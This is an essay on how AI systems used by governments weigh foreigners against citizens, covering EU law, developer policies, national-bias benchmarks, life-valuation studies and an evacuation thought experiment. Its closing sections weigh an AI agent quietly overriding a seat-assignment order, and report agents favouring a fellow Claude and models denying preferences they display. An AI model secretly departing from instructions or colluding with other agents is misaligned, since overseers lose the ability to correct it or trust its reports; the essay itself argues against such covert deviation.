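These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply, and until the end of 2030 for AI in the EU's large border and visa databases. The Act's main protections for migrants are therefore not yet in force in late 2026. Its bans have applied since February 2025, but the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it would not stop a border agency from using software meant to detect nervousness.

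Migrants will also get less protection than other people under the EU's AI Act, even after 2027. Agencies must register their migration systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Two people must normally confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it, but governments can waive this at borders. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defense or national security. It covers affected people "located in the Union", so it is unclear whether someone applying for a visa from Lagos could demand an explanation of the decision.

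### Judged by a machine

Someone might object to these systems even if they made no mistakes. The philosopher Branford argues in *Dehumanising Borders* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) that AI can't preserve equal relations between migrants and the citizens of the country they want to enter.

Branford starts from relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is mainly about how people treat one another rather than how much they have. He imagines two domes with identical resources and one passage between them. The residents of Dome A come and go as they like but decide whether anyone from Dome B may enter. Nobody in Dome B is poorer for it, yet Branford thinks the arrangement marks them as inferior. He sees real borders similarly. Citizens exercise power over migrants through officials who act for them, and those officials often apply fixed criteria without attending to the individual migrant.

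A border agency would need an enormous staff to listen properly to every applicant. AI might reduce that need because it can read thousands of long personal statements without getting tired. Branford objects that systems trained on past decisions may repeat old discrimination, that they assess data points instead of the person, and that applicants often can't find out why they were rejected.

He also thinks even a flawless system would be objectionable, because treating someone as an equal requires recognizing her as a person with claims of her own, and he denies that AI can do this. An agency that hands its decisions to a machine leaves its unequal relationship with migrants in place and adds an intermediary that can't have a relationship with them at all, as if a feudal lord settled his serfs' fates by rolling dice.

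The comparison with dice is unfair to a system that responds to the facts of a case. Some of Branford's evidence that AI only mimics understanding dates from 2021 and may not persuade readers who have used recent models. His point about avoiding responsibility holds up better. A refused applicant may want someone responsible for the decision to have considered what she said, and a machine's refusal doesn't give her that, even when it is correct. Still, she would probably prefer a machine that granted the visa she was entitled to over an inattentive officer who refused it.

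Branford's objection to AI at borders allows for systems that catch officials' errors, though he warns that people tend to defer to a computer's verdict. His argument is also compatible with partiality toward compatriots, since a state could put its citizens first and still have an official hear the foreigner's case. Benvenisti's requirement that governments give a voice to the foreigners they affect supports the same conclusion.

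### What developers tell their models

Many agencies use general-purpose models from private companies that set their own rules for how the models behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the organizations that build services on Claude, and the users of those services. If an embassy runs a Claude chatbot, a visa applicant who writes to it is a user. Anthropic says the embassy may not turn Claude against her basic interests, for instance by having it discriminate against her illegally.

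If an official instead asks Claude to summarize a foreigner's file, the foreigner is not a principal, but Anthropic still wants Claude to care about people in her position. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Goodin's trade minister bargains for his own farmers in much the same way, but Goodin allows this only if the other side also has a competent representative. Anthropic sets no such condition, though it tells Claude to consider people's vulnerability when weighing possible harms. The factors it lists also include how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be, but not nationality.

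OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says in its late-2025 version that the company's models should never be used to facilitate genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance, and it doesn't limit this to any country's citizens. But it also says that a model should not set out to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs it to. A model helping a health ministry with its budget would therefore have no general mission to speak up for patients abroad.

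The companies also bind customers through usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions about migration, law enforcement or national security without human review, and requires them to get OpenAI's approval before using its models for intelligence work. These rules protect foreigners as much as citizens.

Anthropic's policy forbids customers to track people without their consent, but since 2024 the company has made exceptions for selected government agencies. It may let them use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, while still banning domestic surveillance. This limit depends on whether the surveillance is foreign or domestic, and it became the subject of a public fight in 2026.

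### The dispute over domestic surveillance

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop them.

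Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values but supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

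The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that such surveillance was illegal. The department objected to letting a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions, and it is reasonable to be concerned about a private veto over an elected government. But saying that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't answer Amodei, who was worried about surveillance that the law allows.

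Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked these measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the department. After criticism, it added a promise that its systems would not be intentionally used for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

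Nobody in this dispute asked for a limit on the mass surveillance of foreigners abroad. The three statements also protect different people inside the United States. Parnell spoke of Americans. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" includes permanent residents as well as citizens. Anthropic's word "domestic" seems to refer to a place and might cover everyone there. A Ghanaian student in Ohio on a temporary visa is neither an American nor a U.S. person, so only Anthropic's wording might protect her. None of the three statements protects her brother in Accra.

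American law makes a similar distinction. Intelligence agencies generally need a court order to target an American's communications, but a 2008 law let them target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. A 2022 executive order added some protection by requiring that electronic spying be necessary and proportionate and that agencies consider everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality.

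A limit on domestic surveillance doesn't have to imply that Americans' privacy matters more, because a government that can watch all its own residents can find and punish the people who might vote it out. It can't easily do that to voters in Ghana. This argument is close to Blake's reason for treating people under a state's power differently, and like his theory, it covers the student in Ohio. It offers less protection to people abroad whom the same government might sanction or bomb.

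### Advice to governments

The developers' rules describe how models are supposed to behave. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI wrote 400 foreign-policy scenarios to find out what models recommend. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the old border or send troops into the disputed area. They swapped countries in and out of the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

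The advice depended on which country was asking. When the choice was between using force and not using it, three of the models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were generally more restrained than the other models.

Models were usually less likely to advise China and Russia to intervene abroad. But the benchmark counts earthquake relief and food aid as interventions, as well as invasions, so a lower rate could reflect more restraint or less generosity. Jensen and colleagues compared the advice that different governments receive, so their results don't show how much weight a model gives to foreigners' interests relative to citizens'. They also acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare the advice with.

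Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, criticize the benchmark for this and for relying on invented situations. They used 722 records from the United Nations Security Council to test four models on its five permanent members. In one test, they had a model vote as a given country on 66 failed resolutions and compared its votes with the real ones. If a model voting as Britain supported a resolution Britain had opposed, it made Britain look more supportive than it was. Across five such tests, models tended to portray China and Russia as opponents and the United States, Britain and France as supporters.

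The simulated votes are better evidence of bias than another test by Choi and colleagues, because each simulated vote can be compared with a real one. In the other test, they told models that one permanent member had vetoed resolutions that had actually passed, and asked which member it was. The models mostly named Russia. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because nobody had vetoed the resolutions, but Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member in recent years, so it would be a sensible guess if there had been a veto.

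### Lives in different countries

The most widely discussed measurements concern the value models place on human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models two descriptions of the world and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and used the answers to estimate each outcome's utility, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome.

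To compare countries, they used outcomes in which different numbers of people survive, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, while *a* and *b* are numbers that fit the model's answers. The exchange rate is the number of American lives whose utility equals that of one Japanese life. Since ln 1 = 0, one Japanese life has utility *b* for Japan, and solving for *N* gives

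*N* = e^((*b* for Japan − *b* for the US) / *a* for the US)

If the two values of *b* differ by 2.3 and *a* is 1, then *N* is about 10. If *a* is 0.5, the same difference gives about 100. A modest change in the fitted curve can therefore greatly change the exchange rate.

OpenAI's GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth roughly 10 American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When asked directly, the model may deny having any such preference. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems that nobody intended. If an American company had taught its model to put Americans first, we would expect the reverse order.

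Critics object that the method forces a model to rank lives even if it values them equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test of this on GPT-4o using the same countries. When all four possible answers favored one country to some degree, the model ranked the countries unequally. When the options also included "No preference", the model chose it for every pair.

This is damaging, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a forced choice might reveal a preference that the neutral answer hides. A manager who says he has no preference between men and women may still hire mostly men, and a government sometimes has to choose whom to rescue when it can't rescue everyone. The original wording is a bigger problem. The model is asked which state of the world it prefers but isn't told that the people in the other option will die, so it may be choosing between two pieces of good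 news. When a critic reran the experiment and spelled out the deaths, the ratio was less than two American lives to one Japanese life, down from about six with the original wording.

### Newer models

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the method on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their questions covered 50 outcomes, including a death prevented in each of seven world regions. They asked each question on its own and also embedded it in four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script.

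The broad ranking hardly changed, and saving a life generally ranked above receiving money whatever the task. The exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a life nearly doubled from one setting to another.

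Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on traits such as democracy and "better vibes." On the subjective traits, the Claude, Qwen and Mistral models leaned toward poorer countries on average, even though their developers are American, Chinese and French. All five models moved toward richer countries when they got the question without a task. None of the tasks resembled a consular officer's or a diplomat's, so these results don't show how the models would rank people in a visa office.

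He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*. They asked five recent models whether a user should accept money for an hour's delay to an appointment, varying only the offer, from $1 to $25, and the user's country. On average, the models advised accepting at $12.20 for Europeans and $7.50 for Africans. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the figures were $6.30 and $1.10. Another of the five, Mistral Large 3, gave the same $25 figure for all 193 countries after a change of wording.

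Much of this follows income, which accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation between countries in two of the models. Economists often value people's time by what they could earn in it, and He and colleagues don't claim that equal amounts would be fairer. But here the assistant is acting for the user. A Malawian's own assistant would accept less money for an hour of her time than a Norwegian's assistant would for an hour of his, even if no government had told it to.

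### Unchosen bias and ordered priority

None of these studies tested a model that had been instructed to put a particular country's citizens first. They measured leanings the model already had, which could work for or against any government that used it. Compatriot partiality is a policy of favoring one's own people, so a model with no country doesn't practice it merely by ranking Pakistani lives above American ones. An American agency would have to instruct such a model if it wanted Americans to come first, and might have to correct it even if it wanted everyone to count equally.

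In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system treats nationalities differently because officials chose to or because its own past results skew its ratings. British law lets ministers authorize officials to treat nationalities differently in immigration, and the Home Office deliberately included nationality in its visa tool. But the charity that challenged the tool also argued that its past results influenced its later ratings. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally honest, and officers refuse 5 percent of the files they check lightly and 15 percent of those they check closely. If the tool rates only one country's applicants red, and officers therefore check them closely, their refusal rate will be three times as high as the other country's. The department may then take that rate as a reason to keep rating them red.

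This can happen without anyone intending it. Removing nationality from the tool might not stop it if the replacement was trained on the old refusals and could predict an applicant's nationality from her address or bank.

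## Which account should guide an AI agent acting for a government?

Before officials can correct a biased system, they have to decide how much weight it should give to foreigners. Miller, Goodin and their critics developed their theories for people and states. An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal through many steps without asking for instructions at each one. It is neither a person nor a state, and it has no compatriots, although it may work only for one country's citizens.

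### A delegate without compatriots

On Miller's view, an AI agent has no tie of its own to anyone in the country it serves. If it books hospital beds for citizens first, it does so because citizens owe one another care and have told it to help provide that care. Foreigners often work for governments on the same terms. The British barrister Philippe Sands, for example, represented Mauritius in its dispute with Britain over the Chagos Islands. He could argue its claim without becoming Mauritian or caring more about Mauritians than about Britons.

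An agent that acts only on its principal's reasons is also bound by the limits on those reasons. On Miller's account, a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights to benefit its citizens, so it can't authorize a machine to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that the law similarly limits agents, who don't have to obey unlawful instructions and generally have authority to do only what their principals may lawfully do.

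On Miller's view, the duty to help a stranded tourist belongs to his compatriots, who pay for an AI agent and tell it to find him, just as they pay a consul. This holds even if, as some people might think, a machine leaves something out because it can work all night for anybody, whereas a consul may do so because she sees the tourist as one of her own people.

Goodin's model fits an AI agent even more easily, because a lifeguard's responsibility comes from her appointment, not from any tie to the swimmers. A town could appoint any competent foreigner or machine. The machine may not owe anyone general duties, but the officials who appoint it do, and they can't escape the conditions on those duties by handing over the work. The officials may tell the machine to put citizens first only if everyone else has a capable protector too.

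They also keep a back-up responsibility. Goodin warned that appointing one person to a task can excuse everyone else too readily. His example was the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which onlookers supposedly watched without intervening because stopping murders was the job of the police. Later research showed that newspapers had exaggerated the story. A foreign ministry that hands its emergency line to a machine runs the same risk if its staff stop checking the calls.

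### Does everyone need an AI advocate?

Goodin's account permits a trade minister to bargain hard for her own farmers only if her counterpart is bargaining competently for his. That condition may not be met if she uses the best AI agent available and the other country has a poor one or none.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence of how much worse people do when a weaker agent represents them. For a week, Claude models traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained with one another and made deals without human approval. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, every agent used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, and the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

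In two parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The median price was $12. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The employees with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else's, and of the 28 who had each model once, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Other experiments have found smaller losses. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer purchases and found that buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers whose models matched the seller's.

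Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect similar gaps between states. They distinguish whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The number of agents could matter a lot in diplomacy. A rich country might use a thousand agents to check how each clause of a fisheries treaty would work at different catch levels, while its neighbor can afford only three.

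Whether an unequal contest violates Goodin's condition depends on what counts as a competent protector. A doctor who treats her patients well doesn't become less competent when another hospital hires a better one, but an advocate's competence depends partly on her opponent. Still, Goodin accepts that some lawyers are better than others and doesn't object to the good ones practicing. A country that pays 2 percent more for its wheat still has an advocate, and so does one whose ambassador reads the contract herself. But if the other side's agents can rewrite a 900-page agreement overnight, a delegation of two may be unable to protect its country competently, like a defense lawyer who has had no time to open the file.

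People's failure to notice their losses may be more troubling than the losses themselves, because a client who can't see that his lawyer is doing badly has no reason to look for another. Similarly, a government that can't see that its AI agent negotiated badly will sign the treaty and think it did well.

On Goodin's reasoning, a state that wants its agents to bargain without restraint must first make sure the other side has capable agents too. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies that others have proposed for unequal agents: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar capability. A baseline service fits Goodin's reasoning better. Credentials would prevent lopsided deals, but they might leave a country that has only weak agents with no rich country willing to deal with it.

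AI may also narrow the gap. Sharp and colleagues note that widely available agents could do work that used to require expensive experts. A trade ministry with four lawyers would gain more from that than one with four hundred.

Miller doesn't require that everyone have an advocate, but he thinks states must deal fairly with outsiders and counts exploitation as a kind of harm. He could therefore object to terms that a rich state got only because the other side's agent didn't understand them. He would have less reason to object if the terms were reasonable and the agent merely missed a chance to improve them.

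A refugee is in a weaker position than any state because she has fled the government that would normally speak for her. If an asylum agency's AI looks only for inconsistencies in her story, no one looks for evidence that supports it. On Goodin's account, the agency must either give her a representative or have its AI look for supporting evidence as well as inconsistencies.

### One model on both sides

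Rival governments may use the same model. In *Project Deal*, Claude models acted for employees on both sides of every deal, and the employees' ratings of whether each deal had favored one side stayed close to the middle of the scale.

A law firm normally may not represent both sides in a lawsuit, because its lawyers share files and profits. Two copies of a model acting for different governments need not share anything except their training. If each has only its own government's instructions and papers, they are more like two lawyers who went to the same law school than like one lawyer with two clients.

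Shared training can still hurt one side. If the model tends to rate one country's claims as weaker, as some studies of national bias suggest, that country's agent will request too little and the other country's agent will offer too little. Human negotiators with different prejudices might partly correct each other. Two copies of a model may also overlook the same trap in a draft.

Agents may also be too friendly to each other. One employee had told her agent to buy itself a gift, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent replied that it felt "cosmically correct" for them to go to a fellow Claude. This was harmless in an office, but a fisheries minister would not want her agent to give up cod quotas because the other side's agent was also Claude.

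A government would also have to trust the model's developer. If it used an American company's model to negotiate with the United States, it would want to know that the company hadn't biased the model in favor of the United States, and that the US government couldn't order the company to switch the model off during the talks.

With those problems solved, neither Miller nor Goodin would have much reason to object to a shared model. But they might disagree about whether a model that understood both governments' aims should skip negotiation and propose the treaty that would do most for both peoples. Goodin values advocates because people are better off when each has one, so he would have little reason to keep them if a mediator did better still. Miller thinks peoples have an interest in deciding the terms on which they live, so he could object to even a good treaty if neither government had negotiated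 it. Goodin can count that interest too, but he would weigh it against the treaty's benefits.

### An evacuation with too few seats

Miller and Goodin disagree more sharply when people's lives depend on the agent's instructions. The following case illustrates this with invented numbers.

A government's AI agent assigns seats on the last plane out of a city that rebels are about to enter. The plane has 200 seats, and 150 of the government's citizens and 100 foreigners whom no other state is coming to help are waiting at the airport. Everyone on the plane will be safe. A citizen who stays behind has a 2 percent chance of dying, while a foreigner who stays has a 20 percent chance because the rebels regard the foreigners as traitors.

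If citizens go first, all 150 citizens and 50 of the foreigners leave. The other 50 foreigners stay, with 50 × 0.20 = 10 expected deaths. If foreigners go first, all 100 foreigners and 100 of the citizens leave. The other 50 citizens stay, with 50 × 0.02 = 1 expected death.

Suppose the government counts a citizen's life *w* times as much as a foreigner's. Putting citizens first is better only if *w* is greater than 10. Since 50 people stay behind either way, this threshold is the ratio of the two risks, 20 percent to 2 percent. The table shows what happens if the foreigners are in less danger.

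| Risk to a foreigner who stays | Deaths if citizens go first | Deaths if foreigners go first | Citizens first is better if a citizen's life counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | more than 10 times as much |
| 4% | 2 | 1 | more than twice as much |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | any more at all |

The bottom row shows Goodin's normal case. If the foreigners had a government with its own plane on the way, their risk might fall to 2 percent, and putting citizens first would cause no extra deaths. In the original case they have no such protector, so on Goodin's account they should board first. The citizens' government is still responsible for the 50 who stay and must look for another way to get them out. Other states share responsibility for the foreigners, but that helps them little when only one plane is available.

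Miller's verdict is harder to predict. He let a government give scarce flu vaccine to its own vulnerable citizens first, and by analogy it might fly its citizens out first. But when a state is already responsible for everyone concerned, he gives its members only extra weight, not absolute priority. If the foreigners worked as interpreters at the embassy, or if the government told them to come to the airport and wait, they are arguably in its charge. Counting a citizen's life ten times as much would then be very hard to defend. (In August 2021 American officials gave Americans priority for flights out of Kabul, but most of the people the United States flew out were Afghans.)

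The other accounts mostly favor the foreigners. Everyone at the airport is in absolute need, so Blake's theory gives the government no reason to prefer citizens. The citizens would have a better claim if the government had told them to wait for this plane when they could still have left by road, but that claim would come from the instruction rather than their citizenship. McMahan lets a parent save one child before two strangers and thinks the tie between compatriots is weaker, so he could hardly accept saving one citizen before ten foreigners. A state with a prerogative like Scheffler's would need an *M* of at least 9 to put its citizens first, since letting the foreigners go first saves nine more lives overall and costs one citizen's life.

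### Who may decide that the assignment has failed?

Suppose the government has told the agent to put citizens first, and the agent calculates that this will probably lead to nine more deaths. It could follow the instruction and report the problem, openly refuse, or quietly give the seats to the foreigners.

Goodin's theory may not support giving them the seats. He thinks general duties can override the special duties that derive from them, but he says that changing who is responsible for whom is "an issue to be taken up at another level, and in another forum." This advice was unsatisfying for states, since no forum regularly reviews which state should look after whom. It works better for an AI agent, because a minister can quickly change its instructions.

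The minister may also know more than the agent. The estimate of 20 percent might rest on rumors, or on claims by people who badly wanted to get on the plane. Another country might be sending helicopters that night. Such facts could change the answer even for someone who has already decided how much citizens should count. For example, a government that counts a citizen's life three times as much as a foreigner's should let the foreigners go first if their risk is 20 percent, but not if it is 5 percent.

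Reporting is only useful if somebody responds. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) want governments to keep meaningful human oversight when machines take over decisions once left to officials' discretion. A logged warning doesn't provide that oversight if nobody reads it until the plane has landed. The agent should tell a particular official, while there is still time, that the present order will probably lead to nine more deaths, and ask whether to keep it. The government can also decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers, for example wait twenty minutes and then fill the seats by risk. The agent would then be using authority that the government gave it.

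### Departing from the mandate

People sometimes admire officials who break their instructions to save foreigners. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese vice-consul in Lithuania, issued about two thousand transit visas, mostly to Jewish refugees, many of whom didn't meet his government's requirements. An agent in his position that only filed a report would not have saved any of these refugees.

It doesn't follow that an AI agent should be free to do the same. Sugihara was one man in one city, and if he had judged badly, the damage would have been limited. A government may run copies of the same model in every embassy, and they could all make the same mistake at once. Models have also given odd and inconsistent answers about whose lives matter more. An agent that overrode its instructions whenever it judged the stakes high enough might act on one of those leanings and justify it as humanitarian.

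Secrecy makes this worse. If the agent changes the passenger list without telling anyone, the minister can't correct a mistaken estimate, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent had a good reason or malfunctioned. The minister may also plan the next evacuation assuming the citizens have left when 50 are still in the city.

A drawback of this argument is that where a government's policy is cruel, agents that never depart from it will carry it out more thoroughly than human officials would. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly point out that a would-be dictator now depends on soldiers and clerks who may refuse to cooperate, and that replacing them with obedient machines would remove that obstacle. So governments have reason to keep people with real discretion in posts like Sugihara's, and to build agents that can refuse.

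### Refusing openly

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals when they expect to get away with it. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and American civil servants have some right to refuse them. An AI agent that takes over their work should be at least as hard to misuse.

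They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which does lasting damage to the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only persons. They therefore propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) regards this idea as the proposal's central innovation. Foreigners abroad need such duties at least as much, because they can seldom sue the government whose agent has harmed them.

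But the law may protect those foreigners poorly. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer legal limits to values chosen by a developer, because laws in a republic come from the people's representatives. That is a good reason for citizens to accept the limits, but a much weaker one for people who had no vote on them, and most countries' laws are partial to citizens. Putting citizens first on the plane is probably lawful, so a law-following agent would have no legal ground to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many immoral actions are legal.

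The agent must also work out what the law requires. If it relies on its own reasoning, they warn, it may reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many of the rules that bind governments never reach a court, and disputes about people abroad are especially unlikely to.

Strict obedience can even make foreigners worse off. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that automation can lead to aggressive enforcement of rules that officials rarely enforce and that legislators never meant to be applied that way. A human consul may overlook a missing stamp when a family is in danger, but an AI consul that rigidly followed the law would have turned away many of the people Sugihara helped.

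Treaties give foreigners more of a voice, since their own governments help write them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Each state could then be more confident that its rivals' agents would comply with that treaty. The proposal concentrates on new treaties about AI and leaves agents that would follow human rights treaties to later work. It would also help stateless people least, and they are Goodin's greatest concern. They have no government to negotiate for them, though a human rights treaty could still cover them.

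Some workshop participants suggested giving AI systems fiduciary duties to a wider group, perhaps the general public. If that public included foreigners, the agent would become something like Benvenisti's trustee of humanity. It would then have to balance its principal's interests against everyone else's, which is the judgment on which Miller and Goodin disagree.

Refusal can also be dangerous. If the agent stops assigning seats and nobody can replace it in time, the plane may leave empty. The expected number of deaths would then be 150 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.20 = 23, more than twice as many as if citizens went first. An agent with an objection should raise it early and refuse no more than it has to. It might leave the choice of who stays behind to an official and keep boarding the people who would have a seat under any plan.

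Since the accounts conflict on the ten-to-one choice, an agent that settled it alone would take the decision away from the people it works for. It can still ask Goodin's question, whether anyone affected has no protector, and tell the minister the answer. That would be useful even to a minister who agrees with Miller, because the weight Miller allows compatriots also depends on who else is responsible for the foreigners.

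The accounts agree on some instructions. If citizens go first, 50 seats remain, and none of the accounts would allow the government to leave them empty just to avoid checking foreigners' papers. Leaving them empty would raise the expected number of deaths from 10 to 20 and help no citizen. The accounts also rule out giving the rebels the foreigners' names in exchange for the citizens' safe passage. An agent should refuse to send the names, even if no law forbids it.
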